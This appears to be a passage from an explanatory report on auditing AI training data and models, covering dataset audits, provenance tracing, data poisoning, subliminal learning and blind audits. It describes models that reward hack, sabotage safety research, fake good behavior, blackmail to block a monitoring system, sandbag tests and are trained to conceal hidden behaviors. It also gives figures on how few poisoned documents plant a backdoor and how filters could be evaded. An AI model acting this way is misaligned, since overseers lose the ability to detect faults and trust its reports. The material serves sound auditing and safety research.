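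The audit also tested a safeguard, the program that marks faces for blurring. In the curators' own comparison, it had missed about 9 percent of faces. Hong and colleagues checked 139 images that contained a face and came with someone's full name and religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Twenty had no mark, so the download software would have left their faces visible. The researchers estimate that the whole dataset contains at least 100 million unmarked faces.

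A random sample works well for common faults like these, but poorly for rare ones. If a perfect search of 12.8 million random entries finds no example of something, the full dataset could still contain up to about 3,000 examples, by the 3/*n* rule. Thiel's team instead searched where illegal images were most likely to be. They found far more than they would have in a random sample of the same size, but their results cannot be used to estimate the total in the same way.

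### Licenses and consent

A dataset with no illegal or private material can still contain work that its owners never agreed to share. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers, audits datasets by tracing their licenses and the terms of their source websites. Site owners often state their wishes in *robots.txt*, a file that lists what automated programs may fetch. Hong and colleagues, citing earlier audits of this kind, note that since 2023 site owners have changed these files to restrict scraping for AI. Compliance is voluntary, and CommonPool's snapshots predate many of those changes.

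CommonPool's license permits commercial use, but it covers only the table of links and captions. The rights to each image still belong to whoever held them before, so an auditor has to check more than the dataset's license before a company trains on the images.

Consent can also change after collection. Every image in CommonPool was available when the curators built the dataset in March 2023, but by April 2025, 21.4 percent of the links in the sample had stopped working. In about a fifth of these failures, the server refused access, even though some of the images still opened in an ordinary browser. Hong and colleagues interpret the refusals as an explicit rejection of consent. Some may have another cause, since site owners also block automated programs to save bandwidth.

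The researchers found a login screen on one website that supplied 0.4 percent of CommonPool. If the screen was already there in 2023, rather than added later, the images may never have been legally public. An inspection two years afterward can't show when the owner added it, because CommonPool has no record of what the site looked like in 2023.

### Searching a corpus and tracing an output

Text datasets allow a more direct search. An auditor who suspects that a model learned a false refund rule can search the training data for the rule's wording, if someone has indexed the data. One such index, a *suffix array*, lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. A program can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions.

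OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), uses this kind of index to search trillions of training tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, for text that matches a model's answer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into models' inner workings, the program splits the answer into tokens and, from the start of each word, finds the longest run that appears word for word in the training data. It then trims runs that would break a word and discards any that lie inside a longer one. Given an answer about the singer Celine Dion, it returned runs such as "Born on March 30, 1968, in" along with the documents that contain them.

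Small changes in wording can defeat this method, which relies on exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did better than a rival method, HST, on 7-token snippets, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below HST on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results, because the new names split each match into short fragments that many documents share. The paper describes these tests as preliminary, and they covered only code, but rewording a sentence breaks an exact match in the same way.

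A match also doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The model may have learned Dion's birthday from many other pages, or from one that phrased it differently. Data attribution methods such as *TRAK* (2023) are designed to identify the training examples that produced a given behavior. In one test of such methods, researchers train a language model further on a set of abstracts and record which facts it gets right only afterward. The method then has to find the abstracts that taught the model each fact. But the test counts an abstract as correct if it states the fact, so a method can score well by finding relevant text without showing which text changed the model.

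### What human raters rewarded

The human ratings that developers use in post-training are often choices between two answers. If raters tend to favor agreeable answers, the tendency appears only across thousands of comparisons, so reading individual ones won't reveal it.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that doesn't require the auditor to guess the tendency first. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, then rewrites that list as a combination of a few features, which people can describe in plain language. Finally, the method selects the features that best predict which answer raters chose. One such feature was "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers". In an earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, five to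 ten such concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in six widely studied datasets. In the later paper's seven datasets, a small number of features again explained most of the signal.

The method separates the preferences raters express from those a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair refuse an unjustified refund, the dataset cannot measure how raters feel about refusals, however many comparisons it contains. An auditor could thus discover that the developer never collected the evidence the retailer needs.

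An older approach, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), summarizes preference data as a list of written principles, which people can read to look for bias. It then tests the principles by having AI annotators apply them. Both approaches describe what is common in a dataset, so a few dozen planted comparisons among a hundred thousand would hardly affect the summary. Also, a feature that predicts raters' choices may not be the reason for them. For example, raters may choose answers with headers because those answers happen to be better researched.

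### Content planted to escape notice

LAION's auditors had lists of known images, and Hong and colleagues knew what a passport looks like, but there is no published list of the pages an attacker has planted. Random sampling is little help. In one experiment, 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor. If a dataset contained that many, a 0.1 percent sample would have only a 22 percent chance of including even one of them, and a reader would still have to recognize it.

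*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on secret tampering with AI systems, describes data auditing as "significantly underdeveloped". It gives the example of a filter that catches 99.9 percent of poisoned text. The 250 documents averaged 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens in total. To get that many tokens past the filter, an attacker must plant a thousand times as many, about 287 million. A very large model might train on 100 trillion tokens, so the attacker needs to control only 0.00029 percent of them.

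The percentage makes the attack look easier than it is. At the same length per document, 287 million tokens is 250,000 documents, all of which the attacker has to publish and the developer has to collect. The filter has multiplied the number of documents needed by a thousand, and that many related pages are easier to notice than 250. The calculation also assumes that the same small number of documents would work on a model with 5 trillion parameters, although the experiment tested models only up to 13 billion. On the other hand, it treats the catch rate as fixed, and an attacker who finds a kind of page that the filter always passes needs only the original 250 documents.

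False alarms are another problem, which Banerjee and Aarne mention but leave out of the calculation. If the filter wrongly flagged one harmless token in a thousand, it would remove 100 billion harmless tokens along with the 287 million poisoned ones. Only about 0.3 percent of the flagged text would be poisoned, so inspectors couldn't realistically confirm the filter's findings by hand.

Some poisoned training data can't be recognized by reading it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In *inductive backdoors*, neither the trigger nor the bad behavior appears in the data, and the model learns both by generalizing. In *subliminal learning*, one model's traits pass to another through text unrelated to those traits, provided both models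 come from the same base model. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects any of the three.

Banerjee and Aarne consider a narrower search more promising. Looking for the training examples behind a known problem, such as a model writing insecure code, is easier than looking for every possible kind of poison. They also recommend *canary testing*, in which a developer plants known bad samples and checks whether its filters catch them. This stress test of the data stage would replace assumed catch rates, such as 99.9 percent, with measured ones, though only for the kinds of poison that the testers plant.

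### When the data is secret

Thiel could audit LAION-5B because LAION had published it. He told Hendrix he suspected other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but nobody outside those companies could check. Hong and colleagues could not determine whether any popular commercial model had been trained on CommonPool. Outsiders have to infer what is in a closed dataset from the model trained on it.

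One way to inspect training data is *membership inference*, in which an auditor guesses whether a particular text was in it. A model usually assigns higher probabilities to the words of a text it has trained on, so the auditor measures how well the model predicts the text and guesses that it was in the training data if the score passes a threshold. The auditor needs at least grey-box access to see those probabilities.

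The threshold is hard to choose because a model also predicts a standard contract or a famous speech well, having seen many similar texts. To measure how often the method wrongly flags a text, the auditor needs comparable texts that were definitely not in the training data, and with a closed dataset only the developer can identify them. Auditors can use texts written after the model was trained, but then the method may only be distinguishing old writing from new.

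Even a modest false-positive rate can make most flags wrong when the developer used few of the articles being checked. For example, a publisher might check 10,000 articles, of which the developer used 100, with a method that flags 60 percent of the used articles and 10 percent of the others. The method would flag 60 articles correctly and 990 wrongly, so a flagged article would have only about a 6 percent chance of having been in the training data.

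A publisher can avoid the problem by generating 1,000 random codes before putting an article online, picking one at random and adding it to the page. If a model never trained on the page, the chance that it assigns that code a higher probability than any of the other 999 is one in a thousand. The method needs no information from the developer, but it doesn't work for articles already published without a code, and a developer that removes unusual strings from its training data will defeat it.

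The other way is to get the model to reproduce its training data. Hong and colleagues cite researchers who extracted memorized text from ChatGPT, including personal information, and others who recovered more than a thousand training images from several image generators. In some cases, giving the generator a caption from its training data produced a nearly identical picture. A long word-for-word copy is much better evidence that a text was in the training data than the model assigning it a high probability, because a model is very unlikely to produce such a copy by chance.

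But failing to extract something is weak evidence that it wasn't in the training data. A thousand images are a tiny share of datasets that contain billions, and a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. A copy also doesn't identify the page it came from, since the same resume may be on several sites. And if a product can look up pages while it answers, as the retailer's chatbot can, the copied text may come from a page it just retrieved rather than from its training data.

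## Experiments that plant a fault upstream and measure it in the finished model

Auditors who inspect a dataset or question a model rarely know which faults it contains. In a fault-propagation experiment, researchers plant the fault themselves and compare the finished model with one from an otherwise identical pipeline. If the two models differ by more than repeated runs of the same pipeline do, the planted fault probably caused the difference.

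These experiments are the strictest form of end-to-end test, but they are expensive because each comparison needs at least two trained models. Most therefore study one kind of fault and use models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### A search for the most damaging errors

Ordinary mistakes in data can harm a model as badly as an attack. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SAVAGE, a program that searches for the realistic errors that most harm a given pipeline that uses tables, such as loan applications or medical records. Earlier stress tests mostly deleted values or changed labels at random, but gaps in real tables tend to follow a pattern. Zhu and colleagues examined more than 1,100 incomplete columns in 398 public census tables. For 91 percent of those columns, the other columns were enough to predict accurately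 where the gaps were.

SAVAGE searches on two levels. The upper level chooses which columns determine whether a row receives an error. It tries single columns first, such as age or type of work, keeps the most damaging ones, and adds columns to them one at a time until the damage stops growing or the pattern reaches a size limit. For each set of columns, the lower level tunes details such as the age range and the share of matching rows to corrupt. It begins with random settings, then favors settings like those that did the most damage.

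Each trial corrupts the training data, reruns the whole pipeline (including any software that repairs faulty data), and scores the new model. The user limits how many rows may contain errors and can rule out error patterns that would never occur in practice.

One test used the records of 905 people to predict type 2 diabetes. The most damaging pattern of errors was missing values in the training records of people who had diabetes but no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. With errors in 10 percent of rows, this pattern lowered the model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1, from 0.95 to 0.81. Patterns that other researchers had designed by hand lowered it only to 0.88. With errors in 30 percent of rows, the score was 0.36 with the most damaging pattern and 0.87 with the hand-designed ones.

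A second comparison used census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. It measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Zhu and colleagues left gaps in 10 percent of rows and ran a cleaning program to repair them before training. The worst of 100 random corruptions left the AUC at 0.85, and the better of two established poisoning methods lowered it to 0.79. SAVAGE lowered it to 0.58, even though the cleaning program was designed to fix this kind of fault.

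According to the paper's abstract, corrupting around 5 percent of the data is enough to cause severe damage, although most of the paper's detailed results involve 10 percent or more. These are also worst cases, because the search finds a pattern that would do great harm, and the user has to judge how likely that pattern is.

Zhu and colleagues also picked 20 random groups of people and tried to make the model inaccurate for each one. In over 90 percent of cases, SAVAGE did more than twice as much damage as a method that corrupted only the group's own records, mainly because the most harmful errors could be in other people's records. An auditor who examined only the affected group's records might therefore find nothing wrong.

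Zhu and colleagues tested SAVAGE on logistic regression, decision trees, random forests and a neural network with ten neurons in its one hidden layer, none of which is a generative model. SAVAGE took less than 20 minutes on a sample of 30,000 loan records, but they estimated it would take 17.8 hours on the full 3.2 million, because it retrains the model for every candidate error. A developer whose model takes weeks to train can't retrain it that many times. Error patterns that SAVAGE found on 1 percent of the loan data did similar harm on the full dataset, so a developer might search on small language models instead, but the paper gives no evidence that the patterns would carry over to large ones.

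### 250 documents among 260 billion tokens

Experiments on language models usually plant a single fault and vary its amount. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data and trained each combination three times, producing 72 models.

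The documents were designed to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The team compared the *perplexity* of each model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict, and the team counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

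The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. As a share of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, that is

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent

This is about one token in 620,000. For the 600-million-parameter model, the same documents were 0.0035 percent of a standard-sized dataset. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For the largest dataset, that would mean about 155,000 documents. (Banerjee and Aarne's filter calculation assumed 1,150 tokens per document. With 1,680, the attacker's share of the data would be about half as large again, but the number of documents would stay the same.)

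Souly and colleagues measured the models straight after pre-training and did not test whether safety training removes the backdoor. They chose gibberish output partly because it appears without any further training. The result therefore applies to an intermediate model that customers would never use directly.

Two smaller experiments give some idea of what later training might do. In the first, the team poisoned a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German, then continued pre-training on clean data. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. In the second, they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The backdoor's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned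 examples, and the models still refused when the trigger was absent.

### Poison that survives the later stages

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made the finished agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

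The team tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type in an ordinary request. They ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 prompts containing the trigger and counted a prompt as a success if any run produced the malicious command.

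| Model size | Company name in a file path | String of rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 runs is appropriate for modeling an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it gives higher rates than a single run would. If every prompt had the same chance *q* of success on each run, then 1 − (1 − *q*)³² = 0.927, so *q* is about 8 percent. If some prompts worked better than others, the average chance per run was higher.

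The poison caused the backdoor. Models trained without it never produced the command, even when the trigger was present, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06 percent of runs without the trigger. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3 percent, so these benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor.

Hu and colleagues also measured the attack's success rate after each training stage. The attack rarely worked right after pre-training, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. Fine-tuning on clean examples taught it that format, which allowed the backdoor to work. The later clean stages did not remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the success rate was 92.0 percent after fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after training on human preferences,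 and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. A tester who examined only the pre-trained model would probably have passed it.

Inspecting the data might not have caught it either. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update, worked far better than imitation conversations. With the file-path trigger, the rates at the largest size were 92.7 percent for prose and 3.2 percent for conversations. Prose is also harder to filter out because it doesn't have the telltale layout of a conversation.

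These results don't show that 250 documents would be enough for an attack of this kind. A share of 0.1 percent was roughly 500,000 documents. When the team cut that to 2,500 and used the rare characters, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 1.4 percent of prompts. That figure is from a single training run and is higher than the 0.8 percent they got with 20 times as much poison, so chance played a part. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be more vulnerable because success rose with size, but they didn't test any above 4 billion parameters. They also planted only a fixed command, and don't know whether an attacker could as firmly plant behavior that adapts to its surroundings.

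Similar evidence comes from robotics. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) planted a backdoor in a robot-control model by poisoning 1 percent of its training data. After 5,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean data, the attack's success rate had fallen only from 86.4 to 73.4 percent. The model had also become somewhat worse at ordinary tasks, so part of the drop may reflect a general decline.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

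Some faults reach a model without an attacker. Developers often train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model because this is a cheap way to build a smaller model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that this training can pass the teacher's traits to the student through data unrelated to those traits, an effect called subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They told a teacher that it loved a particular animal, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. After discarding every answer that contained anything else, they trained a student on 10,000 of the rest. A control student received numbers from a teacher with no such instruction. Both students started as copies of the same model as the teacher. The team then asked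 each student to name its favorite animal.

The effect also appeared in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, where it was stronger for politicians than for animals. When the teacher favored Donald Trump, its student named him in about 78 percent of answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. In a separate check with the panda numbers, a simple classifier could hardly distinguish the teacher's sequences from the control's, with an AUC of 0.53. A better detector might do more, but a person reading the numbers could not tell the two sets apart.

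However, the effect was uneven. Students of teacher models that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Mistral's Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by freezing a model's weights and training a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. The *rank* determines how large that set is. In their experiments, traits passed on most strongly at intermediate ranks and not at all when the researchers trained every weight. The effect also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4 percent of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 percent without one.

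The replication can't settle this dispute, because van der Weijden and colleagues used only LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes them. A retailer that fine-tunes with LoRA would be exposed even if Nief and colleagues are right, but their results mean that a developer who trains all the weights may face little risk from this effect.

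Models can pass on more than simple preferences to other models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's. In another test, they made a teacher cheat in a computer chess game that it couldn't win honestly. Its student attempted to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model and at most 7.3 percent for students of other teachers.

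In both experiments, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens, which carry more information than finished text. But ordinary text was enough to transfer some skill at counting letters. A student trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved from 27.3 to 44.1 percent accuracy, while a student trained on the original model's answers ended at 26.6 percent. Dubiński and colleagues also used LoRA, so their results don't resolve the objection either.

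Traits transfer less reliably when the teacher and student are different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes this to each model's internal representation of a trait, which is partly specific to that model. A teacher's data therefore mainly influences copies of the same model, so an auditor learns more from a record of which model generated the training data than from reading the data.

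### Narrow training with broad effects

A small fault in training can also spread to behavior that nobody trained. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the model then misbehaved on tasks unrelated to code, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. One hypothesis is that the narrow training erodes the earlier safety training. That paper set out to test this by comparing the internal activity of three versions of a coding model.

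Teaching a model to write insecure code is an obvious mistake, but a developer can cause the same problem by accident if the exercises used in reinforcement learning have loopholes. The model can then learn *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing the task. A November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to reward hack in coding exercises went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to be well behaved.

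Researchers outside the company have since reproduced the main result. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so a correct program would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as stopping the program before the tests ran. For comparison, they trained other copies on a version without the loopholes.

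They then measured misbehavior with ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another AI model tried to draw out bad behavior and a judge model rated the replies. The other two came from fictional office scenarios where the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a monitoring system, or frame a colleague to expand its own role. Average misbehavior rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to.

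Anthropic had also found a remedy, which is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still cheats, but the cheating doesn't generalize to other bad behavior. The remedy worked in Jose and Stastny's replication but had no measurable benefit in another by Golechha and colleagues, so developers can't yet depend on it.

Jose and Stastny tested whether an earlier stage could provide the same protection. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model appeared to adopt this view. It spoke well of reward hacking when asked, defended the view in debates, and approved of examples of its own cheating. Yet after learning to cheat, it behaved worse than models trained without the documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, the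 four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

At the middle stage, the model passed every check of whether it held the intended belief, but those checks failed to predict what further training would do to it. This is some of the best evidence for testing how stages interact instead of testing each one separately.

The experiment was artificial in several respects. No honest answer could succeed, the instructions pointed to the loopholes, and the worst behavior occurred in invented scenarios scored by AI judges. The experiment shows that the effect can happen in a 70-billion-parameter model, but not how often loopholes in a company's real exercises cause it.

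The fault can also start before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that examples of cheating in the data for an earlier stage led to far more cheating once reinforcement learning began, and that the cheating carried over to new kinds of task. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that the wider misbehavior can persist after later safety training. A developer who finds this misbehavior in the finished model may have to look two stages back for the cause.

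### Removing knowledge at the source

The persistence of what a model learns in pre-training can also help developers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests the opposite intervention. Before training begins, developers remove documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The paper then tests whether the finished model still lacks that knowledge after an attacker has tried to train it back in.

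This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Safety training teaches such a model to refuse, but a user with the weights can train it to stop refusing. According to *Deep Ignorance*, later training usually fails to remove the internal mechanisms behind unwanted knowledge, whereas filtering the pre-training data produces a safeguard that resists tampering. If so, filtering gives developers protection that later training can't fully provide.

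Testing the finished model is still essential, because only that test can show whether the filter worked. For safety, the researchers used stand-ins from existing datasets and benchmarks instead of actually dangerous knowledge. They don't know how well filtering works on larger and more capable models, and they recommend combining it with methods that interfere with a trained model's harmful internal activity. Even if filtering works, a product connected to the web could look up the information that was filtered out.

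### Changes made after the test

Companies often fine-tune a model after it has passed its tests, and the results may no longer hold even if the new data looks harmless. Van der Weijden and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on numbers generated by teacher models. The numbers contained nothing about politics, animals or how to answer a question. Before fine-tuning, Qwen refused to name a favorite politician about 20 to 25 percent of the time. It refused less often after training on numbers from a teacher that favored a politician, while the control student's refusal rate stayed at the old level. After training on numbers from teachers that favored an animal, the share of proper answers to the question about a favorite animal fell from about 99 percent to about 50, and most of the other replies were muddled.

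Fine-tuning on clean data slightly weakened the backdoor in the robot but brought out the one in the command-line agents. Nobody can predict the effect from the new data alone, so the safe course is to test the model again after fine-tuning.

Compression also leaves a company with a model that differs from the one it tested. Companies often store a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run, which changes many of the weights slightly. But all the experiments described here changed models by training them, so they don't show how often a model that passed a test would fail it after compression.

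Rerunning the old tests on the version that customers will use takes much less compute than retraining, and it would catch changes like the one in Qwen's refusals. It would not have caught the backdoor in the agents unless the testers had already suspected the trigger.

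## Blind audits of models with known hidden behaviors

The researchers who planted a backdoor in the command-line agents could measure it because they knew the trigger, but auditors of a real model don't know what to look for. If the auditors find nothing, either the model has no hidden fault or their methods missed it. Auditing additional ordinary models won't show which is true, because nobody knows how many faults those models contain.

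In a blind audit, researchers test an auditing method by training a hidden behavior into a model and asking an auditor who doesn't know what the behavior is to find it. The share of behaviors the auditor finds shows how well the method detects them, and including harmless models shows how often it raises false alarms. If auditors could reliably find hidden behaviors in a finished model, they would have less reason to inspect how the developer trained it.

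### AuditBench

Earlier blind audits used only a handful of models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has 56, all built from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in particular settings. One model favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

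The team trained each behavior in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The team then gave every model either weaker or stronger training against admitting its behavior, so the 14 behaviors produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under audit and set that model's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the implanted behavior. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 runs.

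Allowing ten guesses is generous, since an auditor can succeed and still give the developer nine wrong leads. AuditBench also contains no harmless models, so false alarms don't lower its success rates.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Helper model writes openings of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Helper model sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
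| Helper model writes questions and the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the model's responses to the agent. This let the agent catch the model that favors Anthropic's researchers, which it rarely did through chat alone. When the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

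The top three tools are black-box, but they require more control than a chat window offers. The retailer's customers can't make its chatbot write their side of the conversation, so the 35.5 percent figure is closer to their situation.

Five of the tools were white-box. Two altered the model's internal activity, and the other three translated that activity into words or recognizable features. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by almost 4 percentage points.

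White-box tools did help with some behaviors. One model was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. However, two of the black-box tools with a helper succeeded in 15. The team had also tuned its tools on 12 models, including this one.

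### Why useful evidence didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent by checking whether the tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behavior. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three explanations for it.

Agents often neglected a good tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text completion without a helper, the agent never used it. When agents could choose the first words of the model's answer, they often picked words the model would probably have written anyway.

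Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat, and in half of those runs the agent used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Models pushed toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false confessions.

Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but drew no useful conclusion from it. One model dealt with impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder results included features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Forming a suspicion is harder than checking one, for human auditors as well as for the agent.

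### How the training affected the audit

How a model was trained mattered nearly as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on models that learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker concealment training, compared with 22.2 percent on models that learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. On the harder group, 9 of the 12 extra tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

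Plain-text completion with a helper had the best overall result, finding 58.0 percent of behaviors, but it did much better on the two groups of models that had learned from documents, where it found 86.6 and 82.6 percent. Since all four groups are the same size, it must have found only about 31 percent in models that had learned from conversations. This lower figure may be the better guide to bad habits that a company's training produces by accident, because there will probably not be thousands of documents describing them.

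The project also produced a fault that nobody had planted. Some models continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's reply. The team discovered this by having a language model scan 11,060 transcripts for unexpected behavior, but needed the training data to explain and fix it. Because of a bug, an average of 11.2 percent of the training pairs in the affected datasets had a user's message where the model's answer belonged. Correcting the data and retraining reduced the problem in the worst model from 66.3 to 0.6 percent of responses, and the team reran all its experiments.

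### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

These results seem to conflict with Casper and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit requires more than black-box access. Their argument rests on several premises:

- A system has far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to choose which ones seem relevant, and this is unreliable for finding failures such as backdoors.
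- The choice of inputs can bias the results. A developer who knows the tests can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.
- Black-box auditors can't study components such as filters separately, and the explanations they get for a model's decisions are often wrong.
- White-box auditors can use gradients to find stronger attacks, study what the model represents internally, and train it further to bring out dormant abilities.
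- Auditors who have the data, code and documentation can design better tests and trace faults to their source.

Internal evidence could also help show that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can only look for pandering in its answers. If she also found that no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether the user was liberal or conservative, she would have stronger evidence that the model wasn't adapting its answers to either side.

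AuditBench mainly tests the claim about studying what a model represents internally, and gives it only modest support. It also provides some evidence about the choice of inputs, since prompts from a helper revealed many behaviors that the agent's own questions hadn't. It doesn't test gradient attacks or further training, because the agent had neither. Nor does it test the premise about data and documentation, because the agent never saw the training data.

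AuditBench's results and Casper and colleagues' argument can both be right. Even the best black-box tool missed the behavior in 42 percent of runs, despite ten guesses, so the benchmark hardly shows that black-box access is sufficient. Casper and colleagues also consider what each kind of access makes possible. An auditor with white-box access can still use every black-box tool, so an ideal auditor would lose nothing by having white-box access. AuditBench measures an imperfect auditor with a limited budget, and noisy information can distract it. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow this gap.

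### Models that hide what they can do

The kind of fault matters too. Varied prompts are a good way to find most of the behaviors in AuditBench, because these are tendencies that appear whenever the subject comes up. But a model that *sandbags* hides an ability during tests, so an auditor has to look for an ability the model doesn't show.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blind audit of five models, also built from Llama 3.3 70B. Two of them deliberately did badly on certain tests. The red team had a password that restored these two models' full performance, which proved the ability was still there. The other three performed normally but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to confuse the auditors.

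The auditors first spent 160 person-hours questioning the models, reading transcripts and applying *probes*, simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, their final count was two correct. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

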